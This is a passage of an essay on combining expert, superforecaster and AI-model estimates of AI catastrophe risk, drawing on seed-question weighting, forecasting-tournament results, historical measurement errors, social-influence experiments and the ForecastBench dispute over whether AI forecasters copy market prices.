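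Suppose the auditor measures estimates in powers of ten and finds a total variance of 2. She attributes 0.4 to the difference between percentages and odds, 0.3 to changes in people's answers over two weeks when the format stayed the same and they learned nothing new, 0.5 to how high or low each panelist's estimates generally are, and 0.8 to panelists' particular views on AI. The first two sources, which make up more than a third of the variance, would have nothing to do with anyone's beliefs about AI. The organisers could reduce them by settling on one format and averaging each person's repeated answers. This would be an improvement and would make the remaining disagreement easier to study.

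She would still not know whether the 0.8 was noise or information, or which format gives better answers. Having everyone use percentages would remove the part of the spread caused by format, but if percentages push estimates up, the whole panel would share that error. Karger says in the interview that nobody knows how to elicit very low probabilities, so his own tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

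## What forecasts that have come due say about those that cannot

A noise audit can show how much people disagree about AI risk, but not whose estimates are more accurate. To judge that, an organiser needs some questions that do resolve. She could ask the same people about next year's AI systems and about extinction, score their answers about next year's systems, and give more weight on extinction to those who scored well. This works only if people who are more accurate about next year's systems are also more accurate about extinction.

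### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology developed a formal version of this idea, called the classical model, in the late 1980s. Analysts have since used it to study nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Colson and Cooke (2017) describe how it works in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. The analyst asks each expert the target questions, which existing data can't answer, and mixes in seed questions from the same field. The experts don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the analyst knows them or soon will. In one study, for example, analysts asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016.

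For each question, an expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. The model scores the expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated person would do as badly as the expert did. On ten seed questions, a well-calibrated person's ranges should miss about once. They would miss three or more times in 7% of cases, but seven or more times in only about one case in 110,000. Informativeness rewards narrow ranges, because very wide ranges rarely miss but tell us little. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff.

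The analyst then averages the experts' whole probability distributions, not the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert's range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the ends gives a range of 5 to 6, a confident answer that neither expert believes. On the beef question, the average of the 48 middle estimates was 533. The true number was 200, and the middle of the averaged distributions was close to that.

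### How well the weights work on hidden questions

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when tested on the same seed questions that had set the weights, but that test is biased in their favor. A fair test would use the target questions, whose answers analysts rarely learn. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights then did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

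Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the studies. If the two methods were equally good, that many wins would happen about once in five million tries. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On the hidden questions, performance weights had slightly worse statistical accuracy than equal weights (0.43 against 0.54).

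Earlier tests gave mixed results. One researcher found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could be chance, and a later pair of researchers found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in 40. These tests hid one seed question at a time, which Cooke argues is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and the record has equal numbers of heads and tails. Each expert deserves half the weight. If the analyst hides one tail, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the weighted forecast gives heads 68% and the hidden tail only 32%. Hiding a head causes the same problem in reverse.

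Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the differences between experts were more than noise. They randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts, so one might have Smith's answer to the first question and Jones's answer to the second. If only chance separated the real experts, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average statistical accuracy was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such studies. About three quarters of the experts gave ranges so poorly calibrated that a standard statistical test would reject them. On these questions, weighting experts equally discards information about who judges uncertainty well.

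A small set of seed questions can still make experts' weights unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, the analysts tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of those the weight ranged from 0 to 100% depending on which three questions the analysts left out.

All of this evidence comes from seed questions. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if experts' scores depend on something particular to the seed questions, the results might not extend to the target questions. That risk seems tolerable when both sets of questions concern the same kind of quantity, such as contamination rates in two kinds of meat. For AI catastrophe, the available seed questions are about things like test scores, research spending and release dates. The experts who predict those well may not be the ones who understand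 what a system far more capable than people would do.

### The first 38 answers from the 2022 tournament

The 2022 tournament collected forecasts on many shorter-run questions as well as long-run estimates. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, summarises the scores.

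Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

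But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The participants' median forecasts were more accurate than their individual ones by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians were slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation.

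These results support averaging. The gain of one standard deviation is large, and it came from a tournament on relevant subjects, with participants who had also estimated the risk of extinction. On the AI questions, however, some error remained after averaging.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
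| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.955 and one of 8.6% gets 0.835. Averaging the two forecasts gives 5.45%, which scores 0.894. The two separate scores average 0.895, so averaging the forecasts reduced the error by only 0.001. Recruiting more people with the same expectations would not have helped, because both groups had made the same mistake about how fast AI would improve.

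*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an earlier miss of this kind, from an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt that tracked forecasts of AI test scores from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, and the actual results fell far into the upper tail of their forecasts.

On climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured about 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less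 accurate on climate. The groups' overall tie could therefore hide two different ways of forecasting, each better suited to some subjects.

### How much the AI misses say about AI risk

The four AI results are only weak evidence that the experts are also closer to the truth about extinction. If we treat the results as separate events, they favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by odds of about 65 to 1. But a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, explains most of them. If we count that surprise once, the odds are somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1.

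Those odds also concern the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the dispute about risk. When the organisers told participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction rose only to 1%. So even a superforecaster who became convinced that AI will progress faster might keep a low risk estimate. The misses are a good reason to expect faster progress and some reason to raise low risk estimates, but they don't show what powerful AI will do.

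### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concludes that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are most credible. An organiser therefore has little basis for using it to choose between high and low estimates of the risk of AI extinction.

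A real link between forecasting skill and estimates of extinction risk could easily have gone unnoticed. Suppose the correlation between them is −0.4 in the general population, so that better forecasters tend to give lower estimates. The organisers recruited only specialists and proven forecasters, who probably differ less in skill than the general population. If their skill varies half as much, the correlation among them falls to about −0.21. If luck also accounts for half the variation in their scores, the observed correlation falls to about −0.15. Luck could well account for that much, since it usually takes about 100 questions to tell a good forecaster from a lucky one. With 169 participants and no real link, chance alone would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.15 about one time in twenty.

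The mix of questions may also have hidden a link between accuracy and extinction estimates. Forecasters who expect little to change would have done well on the unlikely events that never happened and badly on AI, while those who expect rapid change would have done the reverse. If the first group also gives lower estimates of extinction than the second, the two effects could cancel, leaving a correlation near zero across all the questions.

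The result therefore supports neither the low estimates nor the high ones. The superforecasters did not prove more accurate than the experts in the tournament, and although the experts made better forecasts about AI, more accurate participants were not generally more worried. The result does weaken one argument for low estimates. Participants who were good at predicting one another's forecasts had given much lower extinction risks than those who were bad at it, and the simplest explanation was general forecasting skill. If that were right, the more accurate participants should also have given lower estimates, but the institute found no such pattern.

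Weighting the participants by accuracy would also help little. If accuracy is unrelated to risk estimates, mild weights leave the average about where it was. Steep weights like Cooke's could move it a long way, but only by replacing the panel's view with that of a few people, who may have scored well partly by luck.

The two simple rules both beat the individual participants, so a strict system of performance weights would rely heavily on them. But the no-change rule gives a zero risk of human extinction, and so does any rule that extends the trend so far, because humans have never gone extinct. Such a rule would have a perfect record on extinction until an extinction happened.

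### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

The tournament's first results cover only three years, but Tetlock and colleagues waited much longer for theirs. In 1988 they asked 13 people which of 21 potential nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare within 5, 10 and 25 years that they had nuclear weapons. In 1997 they asked 34 people similar questions, and also which national borders would change. They counted anyone who said they had worked on the subject as an expert.

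| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in which a change came within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Experts' average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Rise in Brier score per extra year ahead | 0.002 | 0.005 |

The experts were clearly better on nuclear weapons but no better on borders. As the forecast period lengthened, accuracy fell two and a half times as fast on borders as on weapons. Part of that fall is unavoidable, because more changes occur over a longer period. Someone who knew in advance how often change would come within 25 years, and gave that figure for every case, would have scored about 0.10 on weapons and 0.17 on borders. The forecasters did better overall than this kind of benchmark on both topics. Forecasts over decades can therefore contain information, though how much seems to depend on the subject.

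Averaging helped most at 25 years. At 5 and 10 years, Satopää's Bayesian aggregator, which tries to use forecasters' differing evidence, did better than a simple average, but at 25 years the simple average was slightly ahead. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that forecasters have specialised knowledge worth extracting over short periods, while most of their disagreement over 25 years is noise. This is the most direct evidence that reducing noise still helps at long range.

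But this evidence comes from small samples and fairly easy questions. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that moved slowly, as AI progress has not, and in which change was uncommon but not very rare. They also describe the period as placid. Forecasters could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so anyone who thought an event unlikely had to say 0% or 10%, and 65% of all the answers were 0%. Someone who put a risk at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.01%.

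Few other studies can be compared with this one. Open Philanthropy looked for old long-range forecasts to score and found that most had no probabilities and no simple benchmark for comparison. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in the year 2000, but the available sources gave different figures for that year, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over.

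### A test of nuclear war forecasts that runs until 2097

Tetlock and colleagues also asked the 1997 group how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. This question is the closest to those about AI catastrophe among the long-range questions with partial answers. The table gives the average forecasts.

| Years ahead | Proliferation experts | Other forecasters |
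|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 18% |
| 50 | 29% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 42% |

Nobody used a nuclear weapon in combat between 1997 and 2022, so the experts scored better on the first two rows. They had also been more accurate about which countries would acquire weapons, and their forecasts were more consistent. A 5% risk per decade compounds to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over a century, which matches the experts' forecast. The other group's 13% per decade would compound to 75%, but they forecast 42%. This gives an organiser strong reason to trust the experts, but choosing them barely changes the estimate for 2097, because both groups gave nearly the same figure.

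A seed question can come from the same field as an unresolved question and still be uninformative about the belief that matters most to it. Forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher risks of war over the next century (a correlation of 0.77), but their views on deterrence had no correlation with their forecasts of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons. Forecasts of AI test scores may be just as uninformative about whether someone thinks people can control AI.

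The experts' lead on nuclear war also depends on how history turned out. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' average Brier score would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, reversing the ranking. They say this follows logically, since any group that gives a lower risk than everyone else looks better every year until the disaster and worse afterwards. They recommend the logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for dismissing something that then happens.

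### New scores in 2026, and what 2030 could add

More AI forecasts have come due since the tournament report. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders mostly overestimated it, by a little. Todd says he underestimated it too.

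Forecasts made a year ahead by people who follow AI closely seem to have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the median forecast was 60% and the best score was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

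Other people erred in the opposite direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of very rapid AI development. The measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which a July update raised to about 75%. A panel that included both superforecasters and people like Lifland and Kokotajlo would have had errors in both directions, and averaging could have cancelled some of them. Adding a few people with a different view would have reduced the error about AI progress more than adding many superforecasters.

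Computer programs now make these tests much easier to run. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters equal or beat the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and says researchers need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. An AI forecaster can answer thousands of seed questions in a day, which would remove most of the luck from its score. But the seed questions would still differ from questions about extinction, and an excellent score on elections and benchmarks would have the same limits as a superforecaster's.

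The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel offers a closer match between the scored questions and the subject. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says it wants to find the panelists who were most accurate about near-term AI progress and see what they believe on other topics. Scoring only AI questions would keep out unrelated ones, such as the price of hydrogen, and surveying the panel repeatedly would allow many more questions than the tournament's four AI benchmarks.

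The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It covers topics such as the share of people in work in rich countries, spending on computer research and the global temperature. The results will show whether the tournament's forecasters who did well over three years also do well over eight. If they don't, there is little reason to expect three-year scores to identify good forecasters of 2100. If they do, there is a stronger case for using those scores as a stand-in for accuracy about 2100, though 2100 will still be 70 years away.

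The questions most relevant to AI risk are likely to be informative only if something surprising happens. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts' forecast by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters' by only 99 to 91 if he doesn't. We will learn even less from the questions about catastrophe itself. The AI experts gave a 0.35% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.01%. If no such disaster occurs, the odds between the two forecasts will move by about a third of one percent. The next deadline for that question is 2050.

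## Cases where agreement grew and accuracy did not

Until a question resolves, a panel's organiser can see how closely the members agree but not whether they are right. In other fields, researchers have sometimes learned the answer later and could then check whether agreement had come with accuracy. Physics has one of the longest records because people have measured the same constants repeatedly and published an error range with each result.

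### How physicists agreed on the wrong speed of light

In 1929 Albert Michelson began measuring the speed of light in California. He died early in the work, but his collaborators Pease and Pearson collected almost 3,000 readings over two years and published a result in 1935, claiming higher precision than anyone had before. Other physicists using different equipment got nearly the same speed, and in 1942 Raymond Birge reviewed the evidence and recommended a standard value, but the measurements jumped after the war (Isaac, 2022, *Escape from Zanzibar*).

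| Year | Physicist | Speed of light (km/s) | Stated error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 | 6 |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 | 15 |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 | 10 |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 | 14 |
| 1942 | Birge's recommended value | 299,776 | 4 |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 |

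The modern value is 299,792.458 km/s, so Birge's figure was too low by about four times its stated error.

A careful reader in 1942 could have noticed that the measurements agreed suspiciously well, even without knowing the true speed of light. The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 differ by at most 5 km/s, though their stated errors run from 6 to 15 km/s. If each stated error is a standard deviation, four independent measurements would agree this closely only about 1% of the time. Birge made a similar point in 1957. He found that eight results, obtained by six investigators using four methods, agreed on average twice as well as their stated errors implied.

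Birge thought this happened because investigators stop looking for faults when their results come close to the accepted value. A new precision instrument has many faults at first, which give results far from that value, and the investigator corrects them one by one. Every correction may be sound, but he doesn't search for the faults that remain once his result looks right, so his errors end up resembling everyone else's. Birge had contributed to this himself. In 1942 he recommended the same value he had suggested in 1934, which he had based partly on preliminary data from the California experiment. He had also sorted the California readings into good and bad ones and calculated the stated error of 6 from the good ones. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3, which would have put the true speed within one and a half standard deviations of the 1935 result.

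Isaac takes his title from a story about a ship's captain in Zanzibar who fires a gun at noon every day. The captain sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun. The watch and the clocks always agree, but they could all be hours off.

Outside evidence was needed to expose the error in the accepted speed of light. British engineers working on Oboe, a wartime radar system that guided bombers, found that Birge's value produced systematic errors in distance and that using 299,787.6 km/s instead removed most of them. Carl Aslakson then surveyed long distances with Shoran, an American radar system, and compared some of them with ground surveys. The two disagreed, and when he could find no fault in the equipment or the calculations, he derived the speed of light from the ground distances and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair had analysed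 the same discrepancy for the Army Map Service, and her correction implied 299,792.3 km/s.

Isaac concludes that the radar measurements exposed the error because they were so consistent with one another. If the readings had scattered by hundreds of kilometres per second, nobody would have noticed a gap of 17. Reducing noise can therefore help people find a bias. But Aslakson could compare his readings with the ground surveys, and nobody has a similar reference for the risk of extinction.

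A panel could also borrow a technique physicists use to turn systematic error into noise. In 2021 a team measured the gravitational pull between two tiny gold spheres. Traffic and other movement outside the laboratory also pulled on the spheres, in ways the team could not calculate. So the team moved one sphere back and forth at a regular rhythm and looked for a pull that matched it, which left the outside influences as background scatter. An organiser could do something similar with question wording by writing twenty versions of a question on AI catastrophe and giving each judge one at random. The effects of wording would then show up in the spread of answers and partly cancel in the average. This would not help if all twenty versions pushed the answers in the same direction.

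Physicists now also use blind analysis, deciding how to process the data before they see the final number, so they can't stop making corrections when the result looks plausible. Judges who estimate AI risk as a chain of steps could do the same if the organiser hid the product of their probabilities until they had committed to an estimate for every step. A judge could still multiply roughly in her head, but she would find it harder to adjust her estimates to reach the figure she expected.

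### How often stated error ranges miss

Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff checked whether errors like this were common by comparing old measurements with newer, more precise ones (*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, 1986, reprinted 2002). They used the surprise index, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) explain in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*. The index is the share of new results that fall more than 2.3 old standard deviations from the old result. If errors follow a bell curve and the stated ranges are accurate, it should be 2%.

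The blog Overcoming Bias reports an index of 7% for 306 estimates of particle properties. For seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, it reports a range of 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. One of Henrion and Fischhoff's examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which physicists found 15 years later to be off by three standard deviations. Millikan had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air.

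People have proposed several reasons why physicists' error ranges have been too narrow. Physicists can measure the scatter of their own readings, but they have to guess at the size of faults they haven't found. In the comments on the economist Robin Hanson's blog post, one reader suggested that journals prefer surprising results, and Hanson replied that nearly all studies in this kind of physics get published. Another reader argued that unsuspected faults are very hard to estimate. Hanson answered that difficulty explains error but not bias, since physicists who know that their field's ranges have been too narrow can widen them.

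Difficulty could explain some of the misses. Suppose the real errors are half the stated size for half the measurements and 1.5 times the stated size for the rest. The stated sizes are then right on average, but the index is about 6%, close to the figure for particles. But about 58% of new results would then fall inside the middle range, compared with 50% under a bell curve. Hanson reports that far fewer than 50% did, so the ranges were too narrow overall, as he says.

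Forecasts were more overconfident than measurements. Hammitt and Shlyakhter describe a model of overconfidence that Shlyakhter and others had fitted to old data, including nearly 400 projections of US energy demand in 1990. If errors follow a bell curve, about 5% should exceed two stated standard deviations. In the model, the share is about 25% for physical and environmental measurements and almost 50% for projections of population and energy use. The energy forecasters hadn't said how likely their ranges were to contain the truth, so the researchers assumed 68%, which they considered cautious. Weather forecasters, by contrast, are well calibrated. Hammitt and Shlyakhter credit their experience of many similar forecasts and quick feedback, both of which forecasters of AI catastrophe lack.

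### Groups that see one another's estimates

Physicists who knew the accepted value may have drifted toward it without meaning to. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) directly tested the effect of seeing other people's answers. In groups of twelve, 144 students in Zurich sat in separate cubicles and estimated six quantities five times each, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. On two questions they learned nothing about the others' answers, on two they saw the group's average after each round, and on two they saw everyone's estimates. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so nobody gained by conforming.

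When students saw other people's estimates, the spread of their own estimates shrank sharply and they became more confident, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The true value also tended to lie near the edge of the group's range or outside it, a problem for anyone who uses that range as a guide.

Suppose the five judges on the AI catastrophe panel, who estimated 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 28%, learn that their mean is 10% and each move halfway toward it. Their estimates become 6%, 7.5%, 7.5%, 10% and 19%, which are closer together but still have a mean of 10%. If the right answer were 25%, the original range would have included it and the new one would not.

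But the average judge has improved. By the error equation, if the variance of the estimates falls and their mean stays the same, the average judge's squared error must fall by the same amount. In this example the average Brier score improves by 0.0066 whether or not a catastrophe happens. The Zurich students' individual estimates must also have become more accurate on average, even though their groups' combined estimates hardly changed, so their extra confidence had some basis. Someone who used only the combined estimate gained little, and might have trusted it more because the students were closer to agreement.

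This also explains much of the apparent conflict with later experiments. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six judged proportions over three rounds and saw one another's answers between rounds. The median individual error fell from 11.9 to 10.0, then 9.8, on a scale of 0 to 100, but it would have fallen even if the group's average had not changed.

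Sometimes the group's average improves too. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the combined error fell slightly when students saw the average, and they attribute this partly to the distribution of the estimates, in which most students guessed too low and a few guessed far too high. On the murder question, the true number was 198, the geometric mean of the first estimates was 174 and the ordinary mean was 838. The researchers showed students the ordinary mean but judged the groups by the geometric mean. Students who moved toward the ordinary mean therefore raised the geometric mean, which had been too low on all six questions. If it had been too high, the same feedback would have made it less accurate.

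AI risk estimates are skewed in the same way, with many low figures and a few high ones, so the choice of feedback can change a panel's answer. If the five judges each move halfway toward the group's mean, their final mean is 10%, but if they move halfway toward the median of 5%, it is 7.5%. An organiser who shows a summary between rounds should therefore decide in advance which one to use.

*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces the earlier experimental results in a simulation and concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether social influence is good or bad in general, because the effect depends on how varied and how accurate the group's estimates were at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* likewise attributes the conflicting experimental results to differences in initial estimates. If a group starts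 with a shared bias, according to *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, exchanging estimates gathers people more tightly around the biased answer. The paper suggests using the estimates of people who don't change their answers, since those who know more have less reason to follow the group.

The kind of information people exchange also seems to matter. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* cites findings that people changed their predictions for the worse after seeing how confident others were, but also that groups learning from one another have outperformed their best members. The forecasting teams of the Good Judgment Project, who debated evidence as well as numbers, did better than people working alone. An AI risk panel could exchange evidence in the same way, but it can't find out whether it started with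 a shared bias. Resisting influence would not help the panel much either, because both the sceptics and the concerned participants in the eight-week study of AI risk resisted it, and they can't both have been right.

### Panels of AI models

Language models can provide hundreds of judgments at almost no cost, but even strong models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Giving each model different documents to read would reduce errors caused by their evidence, but not those caused by similar training.

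An organiser could also ask one model to play several experts, such as a worried safety researcher and a sceptical economist. Their estimates might differ a lot, but the differences would come from the roles she had written and from what the model had learned about how such people talk. Adding two more sceptics would lower the average risk without any new evidence. The panel would be easy to enlarge, but every member would share the model's errors about AI.

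### The ForecastBench dispute

The clearest case of forecasters relying on one shared source comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing comparison of AI and human forecasters run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the original design, described in *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), five of the nine sources of questions are datasets such as economic statistics, and the other four are prediction markets and forecasting sites. The dataset questions ask, for example, whether the number of protests in a country will rise. Questions from the markets and forecasting sites already have a public forecast, which the forecasters receive with the question.

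Because market questions can take a long time to resolve, the original design gave each forecast on an open market question a provisional score, its squared distance from the crowd's forecast the day before. If the crowd's forecast is 30%, a system that copies it scores 0, the best possible score, and a system that forecasts 50% scores 0.04, even if 50% is right. Karger and colleagues justify this by arguing that crowd forecasts usually move toward the truth as the deadline approaches, and they replace the provisional score once the outcome is known. That is reasonable for questions that resolve within months, but on a question about 2100, the provisional score would be the only one anyone ever saw.

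The 2026 dispute was about market questions that had resolved. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported that superforecasters were still ahead of GPT-4.5, the best model tested. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that some top human forecasters were no longer confident that they could beat the bots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* then reported that the leading system, from Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters in accuracy (p = 0.41), as were systems from xAI (p = 0.15 and 0.16) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14). Cassi AI's system searches for current information, combines the forecasts of several models and has another model review the reasoning. On market questions,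 it was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median. The Forecasting Research Institute added that it had last collected superforecasts in 2024, and that the results pointed to parity more than to an AI lead.

Within days, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from one round in July 2024. In that round, superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally debate in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also raised the possibility that AI systems were copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been given, and nobody had examined whether the newer systems were doing the same. Good Judgment pointed to a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. The system's explanations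 showed that it had relied heavily on market prices.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by copying the market price it had been shown. The table uses the benchmark's index, on which always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50 |
| The institute's baseline models, without the market price | 51.5 |
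| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| A forecaster who copies the price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters' median from July 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models gained about 16 points from seeing the price, and would have gained more by copying it exactly. About three quarters of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than a forecast that copied the price. In a stricter test, 442 of 527 entries were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. That test is slightly harsh because it uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price forecasters saw.

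Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017 before the allowance). Chance alone could produce about two such results among so many entries. In an earlier survey that Good Judgment quoted, one superforecaster warned that if enough systems entered, one would eventually pass by luck. Dominus replies that other people had singled out these two before the test, so they were not simply the luckiest of 527. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices, and some mentioned them in their reasons.

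*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting organization Vaticinus Research, reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary models. Over 25 rounds, the models added almost no information to the market price, and larger models did not add more than smaller ones. In the one round with human data, superforecasters added at least ten times as much information as the models.

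The institute's claim of parity still holds for the leading system despite these criticisms, because copying the market price would not have produced its score. But the copying analysis changes how to interpret agreement among the other systems. In 77 of 531 sets of forecasts, the correlation with the market price was above 0.95. Those 77 sets would agree very closely, but their average would mostly reflect the price. Dominus cautions that a close match doesn't prove copying, because a skilled forecaster will also land near a good price. The paired runs, in which the same models answered the same questions with and without the price, provide stronger evidence.

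That experiment doesn't need outcomes, so an organiser could repeat it on AI catastrophe. The shared figure would be a published estimate, such as the 5% median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers. She could ask a panel of models for estimates after showing them no figure, the 5% figure, or an invented figure of 0.5%, and measure how far their answers moved. If the answers followed the figure each time, the models' agreement would only show that they had been given the same number.

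### Signs of shared error that an organiser can look for

Each case offers a warning sign, and most of the signs don't depend on knowing the answer.

| Sign | Where it appeared | How to check it on an AI risk panel |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates agree more closely than the judges' stated uncertainty implies | Speed of light before the war | Ask each judge privately for her typical error and compare it with the spread |
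| Answers follow a well-known figure | Speed of light; ForecastBench | Give randomly chosen judges different figures, or none |
| The spread shrinks between rounds although nobody has reported new evidence | Students in Zurich | Save both rounds and ask what each judge learned in between |
| Confidence rises but the combined estimate barely moves | Students in Zurich | Ask for confidence in both rounds |
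| Judges make the same mistakes on questions with known answers | Language models | Score them on short-run AI questions, though their errors about extinction may be different |
| An independent method gives a different answer | Radar surveys | Compare direct estimates with stepwise ones, though neither has a known distance to check against |

The check in the first row can also give a rough estimate of the correlation between the judges' errors. If each judge's typical error is s and the correlation is r, the visible spread is about s√(1 − r). The four measurements from 1935 to 1941 had stated errors of about 12 km/s and a spread of 2.4 km/s, so a physicist in 1942 could have estimated a correlation of about 0.96. The typical error of the average would then be close to 12 km/s, compared with 6 km/s if the errors were independent. The average was 19 km/s too low, so this estimate was too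 small, but it was closer than the one that assumed independence.

Suppose ten specialists on an AI panel give estimates with a spread of 1 percentage point, and each privately says that her estimate could easily be off by 5 points. The correlation is again 0.96, and the average of all ten is barely more reliable than one estimate. This calculation depends on the specialists judging their own errors correctly. If they are overconfident, as the physicists were, the correlation is even higher and the average is less accurate than the calculation suggests.

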